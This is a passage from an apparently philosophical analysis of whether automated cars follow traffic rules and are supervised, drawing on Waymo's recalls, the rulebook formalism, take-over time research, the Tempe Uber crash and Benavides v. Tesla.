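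Philip Pettit's *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990) sets out what following a rule requires. A rule applies to an indefinite range of cases, most of which the follower has never encountered. The follower must be able to identify the rule as something to try to conform to, tell fairly directly what it requires in a new case, and get it wrong. Error must be possible because if whatever a driver did at a stop sign counted as what the rule required, there would be no rule for her to follow.

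These conditions are hard to meet together, because people learn many rules from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose a learner has stopped for twenty school buses and waited each time until the bus folded in its stop arm, the hinged stop sign on its side. Her conduct fits the rule "wait until the arm folds in". If none of the buses seemed to be waiting for her, it fits "wait until the arm folds in, unless the bus seems to be waiting for you" equally well. What makes it true that she was following one of these rules and not the other?

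Pettit takes this puzzle from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. He answers that the examples leave the learner with an inclination to go on in a certain way, and that her rule is the one this inclination picks out when nothing interferes with it. Nobody needs a list of everything that can interfere. When her response clashes with what she did earlier or with what other people do, she and they assume that something has gone wrong and look for the cause, such as glare, haste or a misheard instruction. She can be wrong by her own standard because they treat such clashes as a sign of error.

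An automated car does a little of this. If its tracker registers a stop arm as folded one moment and extended the next, the software has ways to settle which reading is right. The car does much less when its conduct clashes with a rule. When Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, the company's engineers noticed the pattern, searched for the cause and corrected it. In Pettit's sense, the company was following the school bus rule, however imperfectly, and the cars were not.

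Nyholm's definition requires that rules regulate and constrain the pursuit of goals, which is what it means for a rule to govern the car. Merely conforming to a rule is not enough, since the car behind the truck would meet that standard by luck. But the car need not follow rules in Pettit's sense, because an agent that looks for its own mistakes and corrects them by its own standard already has a good part of what Nyholm calls responsible agency, which he treats as a separate achievement. The rule must, however, work through the car's choice of what to do. A mechanical limiter that keeps a truck from exceeding 56 mph also enforces a rule, but it does not respond to signs or influence which path the truck takes.

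One can therefore test for principled agency much as one tests for basic agency, by changing one thing and watching how the car drives. Here, one changes either the rule or how much the car would gain by breaking it.

### How rules get into the software

The simplest way to build in a rule is as a fixed constraint. The planner generates possible paths and discards any that break the rule before scoring the rest. This works until every path breaks some rule. If a fallen tree fills the lane and a solid line marks the lane's edge, a car with a fixed constraint against crossing the line has to wait until somebody moves the tree.

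Engineers can instead attach a penalty to breaking the rule and let the planner add up the penalties for each path. The car can then cross the line to get round the tree, but it will also break any rule treated this way whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

A network trained to imitate human drivers picks up rules in a third way, as habits. It learns to stop at red lights because most people do. Many people also drive slightly over the speed limit and roll through stop signs, and a network that imitates them well will do the same. So stopping at red lights doesn't show that a rule governs the network. Suppose drivers on a street usually do 35 mph, and an engineer replays a drive there in simulation with the speed limit sign changed from 35 to 25. If the car slows down, something in the network is responding to the limit. If it still does 35, the network has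 learned how fast people drive on streets like that one.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the parts maker Aptiv. They note that a car often cannot satisfy all its rules at once, so a useful specification has to cover what the car should do when it must break one.

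In this formalism, a rule is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a number, zero or higher, for how badly the outcome violates the rule. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number might be the time the car spends above 45, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. The rules exclude no outcome in advance, so if every outcome is bad, the car has to pick the least bad one.

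A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it must do better on a more important one. If the order of priority is complete, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical ordering.

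Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle on its side of the road. It can squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. The car squeezes past if keeping to the lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, and crosses the boundary if the order is reversed. If the two rules are unranked, the rulebook doesn't determine which it does. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let developers decide details that the authorities have no view on. Ideally, they suggest, national regulation based on public discussion would set the priorities between conflicting rules.

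The same thing can happen when a car has stopped on a narrow street for a school bus with its stop arm out. The car can wait until the arm folds in or drive past at once. Its software predicts that waiting will take 20 seconds and that the car will be in the bus's way the whole time. The figures are invented, and the rules are much simpler than those in a real car.

| Rule | Measure of violation | Wait | Drive past |
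|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | energy transferred to people | 0 | 0 |
| Stop arm | seconds in motion beside a bus with its arm out | 0 | 5 |
| Blocking | seconds spent in the way of a bus | 20 | 0 |
| Delay | seconds lost on the trip | 20 | 0 |

With the rules ranked as in the table, the two paths tie on collision, and waiting does better on the stop arm rule. The planner does not go on to compare them on blocking or delay, so the car would wait even if the bus stood there for 20 minutes. If the stop arm rule and the blocking rule are swapped, the paths still tie on collision, but the planner next compares them on blocking, where driving past does better, 0 to 20. The car then drives past the bus, although its software contains the same four rules and makes the same predictions.

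A car that adds its penalties together behaves differently. Suppose each second beside the bus adds 10 points, and each second of blocking or delay adds 1. Driving past then totals 50 points and waiting totals 20 + 20 = 40, so the car waits. But if the software predicts that the stop will last 30 seconds, waiting totals 60 points, and the car drives past. The stop arm rule still influences the car, but the car breaks it when waiting would add more points than driving past.

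A wrong ranking can also stay hidden. Suppose a car has the swapped order, with blocking above the stop arm, but its software predicts that it will not be in the bus's way if it waits. Both paths then score 0 on blocking, so the planner moves down to the stop arm rule and the car waits. It behaves exactly as a car with the right order would, and may do so for years. This is another form of Pettit's puzzle about the learner driver, because a long record of correct stops fits both orders. The orders can be distinguished only when the two rules conflict, so anyone testing whether a rule constrains a car should look for conflicts or create them in simulation, which is much more informative than counting the miles it has driven without a violation.

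### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on. According to NHTSA, the car in the Atlanta case that led to a federal investigation stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm.

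Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had already designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

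This closely resembles the worked example with its hidden ranking. Waymo says the cars had not behaved like this before the new release, even though the feature was already there. The new predictions brought two rules into conflict, and the software followed the wrong one. Waymo's fix was to stop the software from ranking "avoid blocking the way" above "stay stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out".

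The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

School districts counted more incidents than Waymo did. The Austin school district cited 19 in a letter, which the NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo about on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Atlanta's schools recorded six more, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). In one of the Austin incidents, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. These figures don't contradict Waymo's, because a school can record a violation for which the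 police never issue a citation. But neither the recall filing nor the districts' counts include how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, so none of these figures gives a rate of compliance.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. But the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo had reported the remedy complete. Waymo has replied that its cars have had no citations since March, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School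 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports.

Most incidents came after the remedy partly because that period was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas schools were in session for more than 30 of the roughly 50 weeks between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If there had been 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen from more than four to two or fewer. NHTSA's statement shows that the remedy did not end the violations, but not how much it reduced them.

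At least one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. The rule appears to have kept the car stopped until it received false information. The car's driving was therefore better governed by the rule than that of the five people, although it ended in the same violation.

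### Construction zones and closed lanes

The construction-zone recall of June 2026 covers 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that these cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

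Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software may have wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing does not break down the seven cars by cause. A car that passes between two cones without hitting either has probably detected both as objects, but it may not have recognised that a row of cones closes a lane. A driving system needs to represent a cone both as a thing to avoid hitting and as a sign that a rule applies, and it can do the first well while failing at the second.

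The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its original filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June. The amended version of 2 July reports that every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Passengers could take freeway rides again from late July.

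Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, and on 19 November the company filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. In the 9 November incidents, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, three days after Waymo updated its software to reduce exposure to such lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to Waymo's recall filing. Like the June filing, the phrase covers both perception and response.

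Waymo was still working on a remedy as of late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second recall in that headline covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already changed Waymo's permit, on 11 November, to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two incidents, which Popa (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding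 back traffic on Interstate 280. A department spokesman stressed that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on US 101, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. This record is evidence about whether the cars are safe, but it doesn't show whether traffic rules govern their driving. A car with excellent reactions could ignore every lane closure and still rarely hit anything. The rule against entering closed lanes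 protects road workers partly by making traffic predictable, and a crash count includes a violation only if it leads to a crash.

Waymo's filings describe cars that repeatedly broke rules about school buses and lane closures, sometimes after a remedy had been applied. Nyholm's premise that the cars strictly follow traffic rules is therefore too strong. Whether the cars also lack principled agency depends on why they broke the rules.

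### Reading a violation

A violation can have at least four explanations. An engineer who can replay the event in simulation can tell most of them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What a replay would show |
|---|---|
| Failure to perceive | With the missing fact entered by hand, the car complies |
| Wrong priority | The car has the facts and a rule, but complies only if the rule moves up |
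| Missing rule | The car has the facts, and there is no rule to move |
| Deliberate design choice | The same as a wrong priority or a missing rule; only the engineers' intentions differ |

Some violations have more than one cause. In the school bus recall, correcting either the prediction or the priority would have made the cars wait. An outsider who reads only that the software "failed to stop" cannot tell whether one or both of these errors caused a violation, so the causes stated in a filing matter more than the number of incidents.

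An agent can be principled and still fail to perceive things its rules apply to. Rules can constrain an agent only through what it registers, and a person who misses a sign behind a tree is still governed by signs. But if a car almost never recognised lane closures, the rule about closures in its code would have almost no effect on its driving. The 24 events in the two freeway recalls do not show that the failure is this common, since nobody has published how many closures the cars respected. However, the failure recurred after two updates, which makes it less plausible that these were isolated lapses.

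A missing rule counts against a car's principled agency only with respect to that rule. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook that is valid everywhere, to which developers add rules for each region. If a company moved into a new state and forgot to add a local rule, its cars would break that rule whenever it interfered with the trip, and would otherwise follow it only by accident. The cars would still have principled agency with respect to red lights and speed limits. Nyholm's phrase "domain-specific" allows for this, provided that anyone who uses it specifies which rules they mean.

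Wrong priorities are the hardest to judge, because a car that breaks one rule to follow another may still be constrained by both. In September 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stop arms to follow the rule against blocking priority vehicles. A person who edges through a red light to let an ambulance pass may also be breaking the law, but she does it out of respect for a different rule. In Waymo's account of the freeway events, as far as priorities explain them, the cars likewise entered a closed lane to avoid other hazards.

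The case would be different if the stop arm rule had yielded to the goal of finishing the trip. Censi and colleagues list path length as a rule in the rulebook, so an engineer can rank it anywhere. If an engineer ranked delay above the stop arm rule in the worked example, the car would drive past the bus whenever waiting would take even a second longer. The stop arm rule would then matter only when two paths took exactly the same time, which almost never happens. A rule ranked below delay in this way does not constrain how the car pursues its goal, even though the rule is in the software. So a good sign that a rule governs a car is that the car sometimes accepts a delay or a longer route to comply with it when it could safely have gone on. The car in Austin did so on 12 January, when it stood still while four human drivers went by.

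Deliberate violations are the clearest evidence against the word "strictly". In the rulebook paper, a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle crosses a double solid line to avoid hitting it, because the engineers have ranked collisions above lane markings. Few people would object to that. Tesla went further with a feature that let its cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when the software detected nobody else nearby. In early 2022, it recalled about 54,000 cars to disable the feature. The cars behaved consistently within the feature's conditions, so a rule governed them, but it was Tesla's rule rather than the traffic code's.

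A replay cannot distinguish a deliberate choice from a wrong priority, because the software may be identical in both cases. Suppose one company ranks blocking above the stop arm by mistake, and another does it on purpose to keep buses moving. Their cars would do the same thing for the same internal reasons, so if one car has principled agency, the other does too. The companies' intentions matter a great deal when deciding whom to blame, but they cannot affect whether the car has principled agency, because the car has no standard of its own by which its ranking could be a mistake.

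Comparing the cars' violations with human lapses is fair up to a point. We do not conclude from the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin that traffic rules fail to govern human driving. But human lapses are largely independent, whereas every car with the same software has the same weaknesses. Seven cars drove through the cones on 18 May, which is better seen as one flaw appearing seven times than as seven separate lapses. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often the software goes wrong in general, but each kind of failure is still serious because it will recur wherever the same conditions do.

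According to Popa, California will lift the freeway ban only if Waymo shows that its cars both detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. A drop in incidents would not be enough to show this, because Waymo could achieve one by routing its cars away from roadworks. Replays would be better evidence if the car stayed out of a closed lane each time, both when entering it would avoid another hazard and when it would be faster.

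## Testing whether a person in the car supervises it

When a car is about to break a rule or hit something, a person at the wheel may still be able to stop it. Nyholm's claim that automated cars have supervised agency depends partly on such people. In a car with driver assistance, the supervisor is normally the occupant. Four conditions have to hold for an occupant to supervise in practice:

- Power: the occupant can brake, steer or switch the system off.
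- Attention: the occupant watches closely enough to notice that the car needs correcting.
- Time: the hazard leaves the occupant enough seconds to act.
- Deference: the car gives way when the occupant acts.

Power and deference are mostly features of the car, so an engineer can check them in a parking lot. Attention and time also depend on the person and the road, and supervision usually fails for lack of one or the other.

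A car can defer perfectly to someone who is not supervising it. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. The car gave way, as the definition of supervised agency requires, but giving way only helps if the person understands the situation better than the software does.

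### Holding the role and exercising it

Someone who switches on a driver assistance system takes on the role of supervisor and keeps it even after falling asleep. To exercise the role, they have to watch the road and be ready to act. In Nyholm's formal definition, some authority supervises the agent and "can stop us". He later writes that the authority "is watching over what the agent is doing" and is able to take over. Both versions require someone to exercise the role, since even the formal one includes supervision as well as the ability to stop the agent.

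But when he applies the definition to cars, he points only to a person who "is able to take over", or to engineers who monitor and update the car. An occupant who is able to take over has the role and the power, but may not be watching, so his claim about cars is easier to satisfy than his definition. Anyone judging a real car should use the definition and ask what the occupant was doing.

Supervision doesn't require an unbroken stare, since a referee who glances at the clock is still refereeing. How long a supervisor can safely look away depends on the road. Suppose a hazard becomes visible at distance $d$ from a car that is travelling at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $a$. If the occupant sometimes looks away for $g$ seconds, and needs $r$ seconds to respond after looking back, they can be sure of stopping in time only if

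$$g + r \le \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The right-hand side is the time the car takes to reach the hazard minus the time it would take to cover its braking distance at full speed.

### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined take-over time as the interval between an alarm or a critical event and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry.

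At 70 mph, a car covers 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another 61 metres to stop, or 146 in total. In experiments that compared drivers with and without a handheld device such as a phone, holding one added 1.33 seconds on average, or about 42 metres at that speed. Looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving the alarm and working out what it means. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, although few experiments tested this.

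These averages are a poor guide to whether a particular driver will respond in time, because crashes come from the slowest responses. Suppose one group's times follow a skewed, log-normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. One driver in a hundred would need more than 6.6 seconds, in which the car would travel over 200 metres. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Practice made people about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where people may respond more slowly because they are in no danger.

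In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car asked the driver to take over, so those figures mostly measure how quickly people respond to an alarm. The supervisor of a Level 2 car often has to notice the problem without one. In experiments that compared the two situations, drivers without an alarm took 0.58 seconds longer. The difference is probably larger on the road, where a driver may go for weeks without having to intervene.

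### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber was using the SUV to test its driving system, and a test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

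| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | not yet detected | none | operator looks down |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two | |
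| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 1 | bicycle | in the car's lane | operator looks up |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | bicycle | in the car's lane | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

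The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

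The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve about 74 metres before the point of impact, at 20 m/s, as Herzberg was entering the lane next to it. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in 22 metres. That left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, for looking away and responding combined. The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds from the same point, because it counted the full time the car needed to stop. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers of Level 2 cars took 2.14 seconds on average to respond. On the longer estimate, an average driver could have looked away for about half a second and still stopped, but Vasquez looked down for five seconds.

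Uber's design relied mainly on the operator to prevent a crash in an emergency, but gave her almost no help. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software suppressed braking for one second, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits when the second ended, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took an average of 0.69 seconds to respond, so the alarm came too late to help.

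The company had also removed other safeguards. Its driving system automatically deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking switched on and ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had put two operators in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. A camera recorded that person, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

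The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that sets in when a machine usually works. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, so making a car more reliable can make its supervisor less effective.

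Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). KTNV reported that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. The timeline suggests that only someone waiting for the alarm would have had to respond instantly, because someone watching the road would have had a couple of seconds.

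Vasquez, the occupant of the car in Tempe, had the role of supervisor and the power to intervene, and the system would have yielded to her at once. Nevertheless, nobody inside was supervising the car in the last few seconds before the crash. Vasquez had probably supervised it earlier in the trip, whenever she watched the road for long enough. Supervision by an occupant can therefore start and stop within one drive, so anyone who claims that a car has supervised agency needs to specify when.

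### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV. Tesla has argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If the pedal did override Autopilot, the car was following the input of a driver who could not see where it was going, much as in Texas.

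In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the larger share to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee admitted that he was distracted, so his failure to supervise was hardly disputed. The plaintiffs' case against Tesla concerned how it had designed and presented the supervisor's role. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that they accused Tesla of exaggerating what Autopilot could do. According to WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence side, the court let a jury hear it because it thought jurors could reasonably find fault with a system that drivers could switch on in conditions it was not designed for. Stricter limits on where Autopilot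 would engage might have reduced misuse that Tesla could foresee.

The court's opinion also mentions a 2016 Tesla video, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In it, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. That is a good description of someone who has the supervisor's role but doesn't supervise. A company that advertises its product this way has a weaker case for putting all the blame on a customer who stops watching.

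Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 and said the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of the three states also filed a brief in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment, order a new trial or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million, based on the amounts awarded against Tesla.

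Another supporter of Tesla argues from the jury's division of fault. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group notes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and says the $200 million award has no legal basis. But a company can be less at fault than the driver and still have been reckless. The foundation also makes the separate claim that Tesla was not reckless.

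### Is it fair to demand attention?

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to a duty to intervene on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they could reasonably be expected to do. If a dangerous situation arose once per million kilometres, a person who travels for an hour a day at 50 km/h would have to stay alert on every trip but would meet one only about every 55 years.

They also consider blaming occupants simply for exposing others to risk by using the car. As Nyholm summarises their answer, this would make blame a matter of luck, because everyone who uses an automated car imposes the same kind of risk, and those whose cars kill someone have only had worse luck than the others. They therefore prefer that all users share the cost.

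One reply is that people who accept a supervisory role also accept its duties. Nyholm notes that many responsibilities depend on a person's role and not on direct control. Lifeguards also spend most of their time watching for something that does not happen, but a lifeguard who watches a film on duty is to blame if a swimmer drowns. Vasquez was in a similar position, since she was paid to monitor the car, had completed a three-week training programme and worked under a policy that banned phone use.

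The reply is strongest when the duty concerns something people can control. People can't guarantee that their minds won't wander after an hour of watching a car drive well, but they can leave a phone in a bag. A fair rule could therefore punish people for choosing to stream a show but not for an ordinary lapse of attention. The argument from unfairness applies much better to such a lapse than to what happened in Tempe.

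How much a person's acceptance of the role counts also depends on what they understood and agreed to. A car owner who taps through a notice has agreed to less, and understood less, than a trained employee. The owner's acceptance counts for even less if the maker has told them that the car drives itself. Anyone who assigns a task that people are known to do badly also takes on duties. Uber could have kept the second operator and reviewed its videos, and car makers can monitor drivers and limit where their systems engage.

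After the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not. The NTSB cannot compel manufacturers to follow this recommendation, but the European Union's General Safety Regulation requires all new cars to have a distraction warning system from July 2026. Records from a camera that tracks the driver's gaze can also provide evidence about supervision by showing how often the driver looked away and for how long.

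Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is a problem for Nyholm even if the reply succeeds in showing that an inattentive occupant can be to blame. Someone who is to blame for not watching the car was not supervising it. In Nyholm's own example of a responsible occupant, the human "is supervising the driving" and would take over if needed. Vasquez would not have taken over in time, so she was responsible because she failed in her role, not because she was supervising the car. The stronger the evidence that people cannot stay alert, the fewer cars we have reason to think are supervised, whatever duties their occupants have accepted.

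### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share the driving. They gave participants hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary and a secondary driver, and either could be a human or a machine. In each case, one or both drivers made an error, and participants indicated how much blame each deserved.

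When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both erred, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. The Tempe crash fits the second case, because the software failed to predict Herzberg's path and the operator failed to watch for her.

Based on these results, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, predicted that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturers, so regulators might have to step in (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Semi-Autonomous Cars*). The Benavides verdict only partly fits this prediction, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Jurors heard evidence about the company's design and advertising, which a short description of a crash leaves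 out, and a single verdict cannot show how courts will usually decide.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider this outcome unfair. The result suggests that knowing about the problem of attention is not enough to change whom people blame.

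Neither experiment can establish what kind of agent the car is. A participant who blames "the car" may mean the software or the company that made the car. Participants in the first experiment also blamed a machine less if a human had erred too, but a human's error doesn't change how the machine works. In Tempe, the software would have misjudged Herzberg's path the same way if Vasquez had been watching the road, although people might then have blamed it very differently.

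## Testing whether remote staff, engineers and police supervise the car

Passengers in a driverless taxi can usually ask it to pull over, but they have no duty to watch the road, and many will be looking at their phones. If anyone supervises the car, it is probably someone outside it. To count as a supervisor, that person must meet the same four conditions as an occupant: power, attention, time and deference.

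| Possible supervisor | What they can see | What they can make the car do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance staff | camera views and data from a car that has requested help | usually take advice, occasionally move or stop | seconds, or minutes if there is a queue |
| Police officers | the car and the street around it | stop, go or turn, if the software recognises the order | at once |
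| Engineers | logs and recordings, mostly afterwards | drive differently on later trips, or avoid an area | hours for a restriction, weeks for a repair |
| Regulators | crash reports, complaints and what companies hand over | nothing directly, but they can restrict the company | days to months |

### What remote staff do

Remote assistance staff answer queries from driverless cars or give them guidance. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how this works. Their replies explain the procedures in some detail but give few numbers.

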